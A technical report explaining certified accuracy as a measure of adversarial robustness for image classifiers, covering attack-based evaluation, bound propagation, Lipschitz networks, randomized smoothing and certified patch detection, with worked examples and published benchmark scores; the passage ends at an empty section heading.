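# Certified accuracy and its limits as a measure of defences for deep-learning classifiers

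## Attacks on classifiers and the two ways to test a defence

Certified accuracy measures how well a machine-learning classifier withstands deliberate tampering with its inputs. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no tampering within a stated limit can change the label. Researchers turned to proofs because the older method, attacking a defence and counting how often it fails, repeatedly produced scores that later attacks lowered.

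A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this report are deep neural networks, which compute a score for every label through many layers of arithmetic and return the label with the highest score. Developers fit the network to a training set of labelled examples, then measure it on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network labels correctly. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and aeroplane. The best published clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.50%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

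That figure is a poor guide to inputs that someone has altered on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change is usually so slight that a person would still give the input the same label. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues added a pattern too faint to see to a photograph, which changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. The label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

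The pattern was not random noise. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is, and the gradient of the loss shows, for each colour value in the image, whether raising that value would make the output worse or better. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that makes the output worse:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The calculation takes little compute, because training a network already requires the same kind of gradient. One of the networks tested misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

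### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this specification the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to produce any wrong label or a particular one. For a malware scanner, the only error that counts may be labelling a malicious program as harmless. A white-box attacker knows the whole network and the details of the defence, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. A defence that survives a white-box attacker also survives a black-box one, but the reverse is not necessarily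 true.

The attacker's capabilities need a limit, because an attacker without one could replace the panda with a real photograph of a gibbon. This limit is the perturbation budget, also written ε, and it requires a way to measure the distance between two images. Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. For example, suppose the attacker changes an image of three grey pixels from 100, 150 and 200 to 102, 149 and 198. The changes are +2, −1 and −2, so the ℓ∞ distance is 2 and the ℓ2 distance is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

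An 8-bit image stores intensities from 0 to 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Researchers usually rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so they write attack budgets as fractions of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 lets the attacker change each red, green and blue value by at most 2 steps on the original scale. A budget of 8/255 allows 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. The attacker may change every value by the maximum amount at once.

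Results under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. A common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 127 steps, or all 3,072 by about 2.3 steps each. The first change is about 16 times larger than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows, while the second is well within that limit.

An adversarial patch attack instead lets the attacker change the pixels inside one small region in any way, but none outside it. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels covers about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but any pixel within it may change from black to white. Patches matter in practice because people can print them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of physical attacks, including patches and stickers that target road-sign detection and patterned clothing that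 targets person detection.

All these budgets rest on the assumption that a change within the limit leaves the true label unchanged. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not confine themselves to small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes. They justify the practice by arguing that a classifier that fails even against these changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, and that a precise limit makes a claim testable.

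### Testing by attack and testing by proof

For a given budget, the goal is to measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so a single image has as many as 17³⁰⁷² permitted variants, a number with 3,780 digits and far too many to try. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

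One way to test a defence is to attack the classifier and count the images it still classifies correctly. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, which repeats the step of Goodfellow and colleagues many times at a smaller size and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The benchmark of Croce and colleagues uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack, each run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. Finding an adversarial example proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such example exists. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A directed attack searches far better than random trials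 do, but it can still miss a failure.

The other way is to prove, for one image at a time, that no permitted change alters the label. This proof is called a certificate. Some methods calculate limits on the network's possible outputs within the budget, while others use a statistical argument about its outputs on noisy copies of the image. A certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. However, a method may fail to find a proof for an image that is safe. Croce and colleagues observe that certified scores often fall far below the true value, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

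The two tests therefore enclose the quantity that neither can measure:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under a particular attack

Certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy, because a correctly labelled image with a certificate keeps its label under every permitted change. Robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under a particular attack, because an image that withstands every permitted change also withstands the changes that attack tries. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack changes the labels of 30 of those, and 45 of the other 60 have certificates. Robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 60%. The remaining 15 images have neither a known attack nor a proof, and only a better attack or a better proof can settle whether they are robust. These bounds require the same test images and the same threat model for all three measures. If a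 certificate holds only with a stated confidence, so does the lower bound.

### How attack scores came down

For many published defences, the gap between robust accuracy and accuracy under attack was very large. Defensive distillation, an early method, retrains a network so that its outputs react less to its inputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that it seemed to cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to under 0.5%, but that it also shrank the gradients that attackers used by a factor of 10³⁰. Shrinking the gradients disables a search that follows them but doesn't remove the adversarial examples, and later attacks got past the defence.

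Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without proofs and had been accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless, so standard attacks stalled. Adapting the attacks was often simple. Some defences first passed the image through a filter that removed fine detail and had no usable gradient. Since the filter's output closely resembles its input, Athalye and colleagues applied the filter when computing the label but ignored it when computing the gradient. Against defences that transformed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each within the threat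 model its inventors had chosen. Five of the seven, taken on their own, fell to an accuracy of 5% or less.

Adversarial training was one defence that withstood the attacks. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47% against perturbations of roughly 8/255, in line with what its inventors had claimed.

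After 2018 it became normal for the inventors of a defence to test it with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed against that particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences whose inventors had already attempted such tests. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

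In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that gives every real class its own "dummy" class. Training steers adversarial examples into the dummy class, and the defence then converts that class back to the correct label. AutoAttack only tries to stop the true label from ranking first, so its altered images tend to land in the dummy class and are still classified correctly. Their attack pushes images away from both classes at once, and it lowered the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52% at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

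This record reflects an asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe, in which an attacker needs one method that works but a defender has to show that none does. Experiments cannot show this, however many attacks fail. In *Position*, a paper otherwise critical of certified defences, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) say that researchers developed them for this reason, since a certificate rules out a whole family of attacks whatever method the attacker uses.

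### Where attack-based benchmarks stand

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, is the main attempt to make attack scores comparable. It fixes the budgets, runs AutoAttack on every entry and lowers an entry's score if anyone finds a stronger attack. It excludes classifiers with random components or without usable gradients, because no standard attack measures them reliably. In April 2026 the best robust accuracy listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, from an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. An undefended network on the same list scored 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. The best robust accuracy for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was 42.66%. The newest entries on both lists date from 2024, which may be due as much to fewer submissions as to slower progress.

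These scores still reflect only the best attack so far, so a better attack can lower them. MeanSparse, an addition to already trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal signals, seemed to raise the leading CIFAR-10 network's score to 75.28%. An attack using the 2018 gradient repair then reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse. The leaderboard shows the same reversal for MeanSparse on a second CIFAR-10 network and on a CIFAR-100 network. Bunzel still gave 75.28% as the record in July 2026. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples (2026)*, no current defence satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the attacks that deployed systems face.

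One entry far down the CIFAR-10 list, a five-layer network from 2020 trained for certification, has a proof as well as an attack score. Its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so its robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. No future attack at 8/255 can bring it below 32.24%. But its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the leading entry, partly because the leading network is much larger and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images.

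## What certified accuracy counts and how it is computed

Certified accuracy always refers to a particular budget. For each test image, a certification method computes the certified radius, which is the largest perturbation for which it can prove that the label stays the same. The score at a budget r is then

CA(r) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and R(xᵢ) ≥ r]

where N is the number of test images, f(xᵢ) the label that the classifier gives to image i, yᵢ the correct label and R(xᵢ) the certified radius. The term 1[…] equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if either fails. Suppose a test set has five images:

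| Image | Classifier's answer | Certified radius | Counts at r = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | yes |
| B | correct | 0.6 | yes |
| C | correct | 0.3 | no, the certificate is too small |
| D | wrong | 1.2 | no, the label is wrong |
| E | none, the classifier abstains | none | no, there is no label |

Here CA(0.5) is 40%. At a budget of 0.25, image C also counts and the score rises to 60%, while at a budget of 1 the score is zero. Certified accuracy is therefore a curve that starts at clean accuracy when the budget is zero and never rises as the budget grows. A published score is one point on this curve, although some papers also give the average certified radius.

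Image D has the largest radius but counts as a failure because its prediction is wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Image E also counts as a failure because the formula gives no credit for abstention, even where abstaining would do less harm than a wrong label.

Image C could have failed for either of two reasons. An attacker may be able to change its label with a perturbation of 0.5, or the label may be safe at 0.5 but the method unable to prove it. The formula treats both cases alike, so certified accuracy can be far lower than accuracy under attack. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. A verifier, which is a program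 that searches for a proof, could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. A second network of the same architecture, trained with certification in mind, scored slightly lower under attack, at 70.71%, but the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images. Certified accuracy depends on both the classifier and the proof method, so the first network's score of 1.2% is almost no guide to how easily an attacker could fool it.

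### Bound propagation

The margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. If the margin against every rival stays above zero for every change within the budget, the network labels the image correctly under all those changes, so both conditions in the formula hold. To prove this, a verifier needs a lower bound on each margin. Bound propagation finds one by computing bounds on every intermediate value in the network, layer by layer.

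The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps one lower and one upper limit for each value. A small network with two inputs shows how it works. Most networks of this kind use the function relu(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the margin be

m = relu(s) − relu(s − 0.5), with s = x₁ + x₂

and let the image be the point (1, 0), where s = 1 and m = 0.5. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 and x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2, so s lies between 0.6 and 1.4. It follows that relu(s) lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and relu(s − 0.5) between 0.1 and 0.9. To get the lowest possible margin, interval arithmetic subtracts the highest value of the second term from the lowest value of the first, 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. The highest possible margin is 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. Since the range from −0.3 to 1.3 includes negative values, the method certifies nothing.

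Yet the margin is 0.5 throughout this budget, because both terms are positive for every permitted s and m = s − (s − 0.5) = 0.5. The interval bound is loose because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on s and rise and fall together. With a budget of 0.1, s lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the interval method bounds m between 0.1 and 0.9, and the image is certified. For a budget of ε, the method gives a lower limit of 0.5 − 4ε, so it can certify any budget below 0.125. An attacker must bring s down to zero to remove the margin, which takes a budget of 0.5, so the true radius is four times the one that intervals can certify.

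A certification method is sound if it never certifies an image whose label some permitted change could alter. Interval bound propagation is sound because the true range of the margin always lies inside the computed one. A sound method is complete if it also certifies every robust image and finds a counterexample for every image that isn't robust. Interval bound propagation is incomplete, as the budget of 0.2 shows. Incompleteness lowers certified accuracy, which is still a lower bound on robust accuracy. With an unsound method, certified accuracy could exceed robust accuracy, so it would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound.

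Complete verifiers usually handle the problem by splitting it into cases, which is called branch and bound. At a budget of 0.3, s in the example lies between 0.4 and 1.6, so the second term may be zero or positive. If s is at least 0.5, the margin is exactly 0.5. If s is below 0.5, the second term is zero and the margin equals s, which is at least 0.4. The margin is positive in both cases, so the verifier can certify the image. But every relu of uncertain sign can double the number of cases, and a real network has many thousands of them. De Palma's verifier tightens its limits within each case to avoid splitting too often. It also stops working on an image after 600 seconds, and a time limit like this makes a complete method incomplete in practice.

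A verifier tests one budget at a time. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier could find an image's radius by repeated halving, testing 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Papers on ℓ∞ robustness usually skip this search and report certified accuracy at one or two standard budgets.

How a network was trained matters as much as which verifier tests it. In an ordinary network the intervals widen from layer to layer until the final limits are useless. Certified training computes these limits during training and adjusts the network to raise the worst-case margin. The networks become easier to certify but less accurate on clean images. In the comparison by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a CIFAR-10 network trained on interval limits alone at 2/255 had 67.49% clean accuracy and 55.99% certified accuracy. Newer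 methods combine two losses:

training loss = (1 − α) × loss on attacked images + α × loss from interval limits

Here α sets the weight of the interval limits. A network trained on this mixture, called MTL-IBP, reached 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy at the same budget. The mixture is not a sound bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

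So far, training with simple intervals has produced better networks than training with more precise methods, even though the intervals give looser limits. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work, that tighter limits make the loss jump abruptly as the parameters change, which makes training harder. Theoretical results also restrict what intervals can certify, however well the network is trained.

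### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another way to get a certificate is to build a network whose outputs cannot change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Under the ℓ2 distance, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 × L. With L = 1 and top scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is 1.4/1.41, or about 0.99, and computing it takes a single run of the network. L is hard to determine, and the usual estimate multiplies the constants of all the layers, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024 and a radius close to zero. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of at most 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances. The certificate is deterministic, but it can still understate the true radius, because L describes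 the steepest change anywhere in the input space. In the example above, the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ budget, so a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of 0.25, half the true one.

### Randomized smoothing

Both approaches so far require detailed knowledge of the network, and verifiers become slow as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It turns an existing classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one that gives an image whatever label the base classifier most often gives to noisy copies of it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius now in general use. They add Gaussian noise, which changes every colour value by a random amount with a typical size of σ. For each image the procedure runs as follows:

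1. Make 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on them and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit p on the true share of votes for the candidate. The limit may be wrong with a probability of at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

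Step 2 uses new copies because the winning label may have won the first vote partly by luck, so reusing those votes would overstate its share. In step 4, the function Φ(z) gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16 when p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5. With the same σ and p = 0.6, the radius is about 0.13.

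The formula comes from asking how far an attacker could reduce the vote. When the attacker moves the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most of the votes must stay the same. Cohen and colleagues showed that the vote falls fastest for a base classifier whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attack. In this worst case the share falls from p to

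Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the attack. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, an attack of size 0.5 leaves the label with at least 91% of the votes, and one of size 1.16 can bring it down to exactly 50%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from the vote share alone. A real network may withstand larger attacks, but proving this would require further information about it.

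The certified radius depends heavily on the number of noisy copies. If 99,000 out of 100,000 copies receive the candidate label, the lower limit is only slightly below 0.99, and the radius shrinks by about 0.02. If 99 out of 100 do, the limit drops to 0.91 and the radius to 0.67. Even if every copy receives the same label, the true share may be below 100%, and the best possible lower limit with n copies is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Certified accuracy therefore drops to zero beyond 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives every image the same label. Reaching 4σ would take about 218,000 copies, and reaching 5σ about 24 million.

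More noise raises this ceiling but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the standard large test, which consists of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues obtained 67% clean accuracy with σ = 0.25 and certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, they certified 12% at a radius of 3, but clean accuracy fell to 44%. Papers often list the best score at each radius. These scores can come from different classifiers, so a single classifier may not achieve them all.

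Abstention also affects systems in use, which would normally classify an image from far fewer copies than the 100,000 needed for certification. In the ImageNet test with σ = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of clean images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can provoke abstentions by moving an image almost to its certified radius, which can bring the vote close to a tie. The certificate still holds there for the ideal smoothed classifier, defined by infinitely many copies, but the sampled version will often abstain.

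Badly matched noise has the same effect. The preprint *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied smoothing to language models that label network traffic as harmless or malicious. An attacker can set some features, such as packet size, but not others, such as the server's response. When Li added noise to all the features, the classifier abstained on up to 68% of inputs. Restricting the noise to features the attacker controls reduced this to 8% on the same dataset, largely because the models had been trained with noise only in those features. Language models are slow to run, so Li used 200 noisy copies per input, a number that limits the radius to about 1.8σ.

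The main practical objection to smoothing is the time it takes to classify all these copies. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that the full set of 50,000 test images would take over 1,500 hours at that speed. They train a second network to predict the vote shares in one run, and subtract a safety margin calibrated on separate images. Their certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the ordinary procedure's. However, their guarantee is weaker, because it holds on average over images from the same source as the calibration images, while Cohen and colleagues' holds separately for each image, wherever it comes from.

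### Two kinds of statistical error

Certificates from a verifier or a Lipschitz bound are deterministic. A smoothing certificate can be false, because an unlucky sample of noise can make the vote look more decisive than it is. With α = 0.001, a test produces on average at most 0.5 false certificates on 500 images, or 10 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which can inflate certified accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their scores "approximate" certified accuracy. Dividing α by 500 gives 99.9% confidence that all 500 certificates hold, and lowers the maximum radius only from 3.8σ to about 3.65σ.

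These figures assume that the researchers did the statistics correctly. The procedure above needs a limit on only one vote share. There is a more generous formula that uses the runner-up's share as well:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ is the share of the leading label and p₂ that of the runner-up. This can certify an image even when the leader has less than half the votes. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 45% and 20%, the radius is 0.18, where the simpler formula would lead to abstention. But the calculation needs limits on several shares that must all hold at once, so the allowance for error has to cover every one of them. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, found that earlier papers had divided the allowance incorrectly, so their certificates did not have the confidence they claimed. Dividing α by the number of classes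 is safe but wasteful when there are 1,000 of them. Delattre and colleagues reduce the waste by grouping unlikely classes together before dividing.

The choice of test images introduces a larger error, one that affects every certification method. Because certification is slow, Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 ImageNet images. If 60% of 500 randomly chosen images count as certified, the 95% margin of error is

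1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points either way. For 10,000 images it is about 1 point. Differences of two or three points between ImageNet papers may therefore mean nothing, unless both papers tested the same images. In that case the comparison is more precise, because the same easy and difficult images affect both scores.

A sample that isn't random can be off by more than this margin. De Palma certified 5.6% of the first 500 test images for one network trained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Six networks trained the same way, including that one, averaged 14.12% in the main results. The gap is far too large for random sampling to explain, so the first 500 images were probably harder than average. De Palma used the small sample only to compare networks with each other, where the images' difficulty matters less.

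### The best published scores

The most useful recent comparison on CIFAR-10 is by Melis and colleagues, who compare their method, AD-CERT, with six others. AD-CERT first trains a teacher network on attacked images. A second network then learns to give the teacher's answers when its inputs are attacked, while interval bounds keep it certifiable. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the seven, 65.08%. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also learns from an adversarially trained teacher. It averaged 64.43% over six training runs, with a higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT, 81.59%. AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy is smaller than the one-point sampling error on 10,000 images, so their order is uncertain. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher network, it reached only 59.80%, which they partly attribute to limited tuning.

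At 8/255, SortNet, an older design with a Lipschitz bound for the ℓ∞ distance, has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, at 40.39%. AD-CERT reaches 35.84%. De Palma suspects that ordinary ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this budget. Neither AD-CERT nor CC-Dist uses training images from outside the dataset. De Palma notes that generated images further improve Lipschitz-bounded networks, so extra data may allow a higher score than 40.39%. SortNet's certified accuracy is 33 percentage points below the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench at the same budget.

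| Test | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | deterministic, verifier |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | deterministic, verifier |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | deterministic, Lipschitz bound |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | deterministic, verifier |
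| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, ℓ∞ 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% | deterministic, verifier |

The last row shows that ℓ∞ certification performs poorly with more classes and more varied images. Even at a budget of 1/255, the verifier certifies only about one image in seven.

The higher certified accuracies reported under ℓ2 can't be compared directly with those under ℓ∞, because the two budgets allow different changes to an image. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a Lipschitz-bounded network with 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracies of 70.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. Under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, its accuracy is 21.0%. SABR, a network trained for that ℓ∞ budget, has a certified accuracy of 35.3%, so its guaranteed minimum is higher than the ℓ2 network's accuracy under attack.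 To cover every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74.

Smoothing was long the only certification method used on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 in 2019. Later that year, Salman and colleagues raised this to 56% in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* by training the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed one. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before passing it to a standard classifier. Both components were already trained on large image collections, so the score does not isolate the effect of the certification method.

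Diffusion models still led the ImageNet comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). The paper's proposed method beat the remaining approaches and ran 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion systems. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), a smoothed network called HyCAS has a clean ImageNet accuracy of 72.3% and a certified accuracy of 32.7% at the much larger ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Some of its other scores, such as 5.42% at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25, are not directly comparable with ordinary smoothing results. That radius is eight times the noise level, while the procedure of Cohen and colleagues can certify radii only up to 3.8 times the noise level, so these scores must rest on a different certificate or calculation.

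Deterministic certificates have begun to reach full-size ImageNet too. Most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with one to two billion parameters by updating the orthogonal matrices directly, which takes much less computation than rebuilding them at every step. Certified accuracy kept rising with size, and at an ℓ2 budget of 1 it exceeded that of earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks by up to 8 percentage points.

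## How a detection threshold trades certified accuracy against false alarms

The scores so far count an image only if the classifier still returns the correct label under attack. A defence can also offer a weaker guarantee by issuing a warning, so that a person or a backup system takes over. Research on adversarial patches covers both aims, which *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines as certified recovery and certified detection. Certified recovery means that the classifier returns the correct label wherever the attacker puts the patch and whatever it contains. Certified detection means that the patch either fails to change the label or triggers a warning.

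Detection usually gives higher certified accuracy, but detectors also warn about some unaltered images. The false alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that trigger a warning. Many detectors have an adjustable detection threshold, τ, and changing it raises or lowers certified accuracy and the false alarm rate together.

### Certified recovery by majority vote

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) obtains recovery certificates by voting. The network classifies the image from one narrow vertical column at a time, with everything else blanked out, and each classification counts as a vote. A 224 × 224 image has 224 such columns, one starting at each pixel across its width, and those at the right edge wrap round to the left. The label with the most votes is the final prediction.

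A patch can affect only the votes of the columns it overlaps. For a patch m pixels wide and columns b pixels wide, there are at most

Δ = m + b − 1

of these, because a column overlaps the patch if it starts at any of the m pixels inside the patch or at any of the b − 1 pixels before it. A 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel columns give Δ = 50. In the worst case, all 50 columns had voted for the winner and the attacker switches every one of them to the runner-up. The winner then loses 50 votes while the runner-up gains 50, so the lead shrinks by 100. The label is certain to survive if the winner leads by more than 2Δ, or 100 votes.

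Suppose "cat" has 150 votes and "dog" has 40. The attacker can narrow this to 100 against 90 at most, so the image is safe. If the votes are 145 against 50, the attacker may be able to make them 95 against 100, and the method cannot certify the image. When only two labels receive votes, the winner needs at least 163 of the 224 votes for the image to be certified.

### Certified detection by masking

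A defender who knew where the patch was could cover it with a grey square. Masking defences don't know the location, so they cover every possible position in turn. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224 × 224 image, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough. They are arranged in six rows and six columns, with neighbouring masks starting at most 33 pixels apart, so that any such patch lies completely under at least one mask. Smaller masks hide less of the object, but the defender needs more of them, and the network has to run once for each.

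The detector works as follows:

1. Run the network on the whole image and record the label.
2. Run the network on every masked version and record each label with its confidence, a score between 0 and 1.
3. If any masked version receives a different label from the whole image with a confidence of at least τ, issue a warning. Otherwise return the label from step 1.

Certification takes place beforehand, on clean test images whose true labels are known. An image is certified if the classifier assigns the true label to every masked version with a confidence of at least τ.

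To see why this suffices, let x be a certified image with true label y, and let x′ be the same image with a patch on it. At least one mask covers the whole patch. The two images differ only inside the patch, so they are identical under that mask, and the network labels both as y with a confidence of at least τ. If the network also labels the unmasked x′ as y, the attack has failed to change the label. If it gives the unmasked x′ any other label, the prediction under the covering mask disagrees with enough confidence to trigger a warning. This argument holds even if the attacker controls every other masked prediction and knows the network, the masks and the threshold, but the patch must be no larger than the size the masks were designed for.

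Raising the detection threshold τ can lower both the false alarm rate and certified accuracy, and never increases either. A clean image triggers a false alarm if some masked prediction disagrees and has a confidence of at least τ, and fewer disagreements reach a higher τ. A certificate requires every masked prediction to have a confidence of at least τ, which is harder when τ is higher.

Five invented clean images, all of cats, show both effects:

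| Image | Label of whole image | Masked predictions | Result at τ = 0.5 | Result at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | all "cat", lowest confidence 0.88 | certified | certified |
| B | cat | all "cat", lowest confidence 0.62 | certified | no warning, not certified |
| C | cat | one "dog" at 0.65, the rest "cat" | warning | no warning, not certified |
| D | cat | one "dog" at 0.90, the rest "cat" | warning | warning |
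| E | dog | one "cat" at 0.70, the rest "dog" | warning | wrong label, no warning |

Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the false alarm rate from 60% to 20%, but it also lowers certified accuracy from 40% to 20%. Image B loses its certificate at τ = 0.8 because an attacker can put a patch in the area covered by the mask whose prediction had a confidence of 0.62, and may be able to turn every other prediction into "dog". The remaining "cat" prediction is then too weak to trigger a warning. The higher threshold also removes the warning on image E, which would have caught a mistake that the network made without any attack.

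### The trade-off in two published defences

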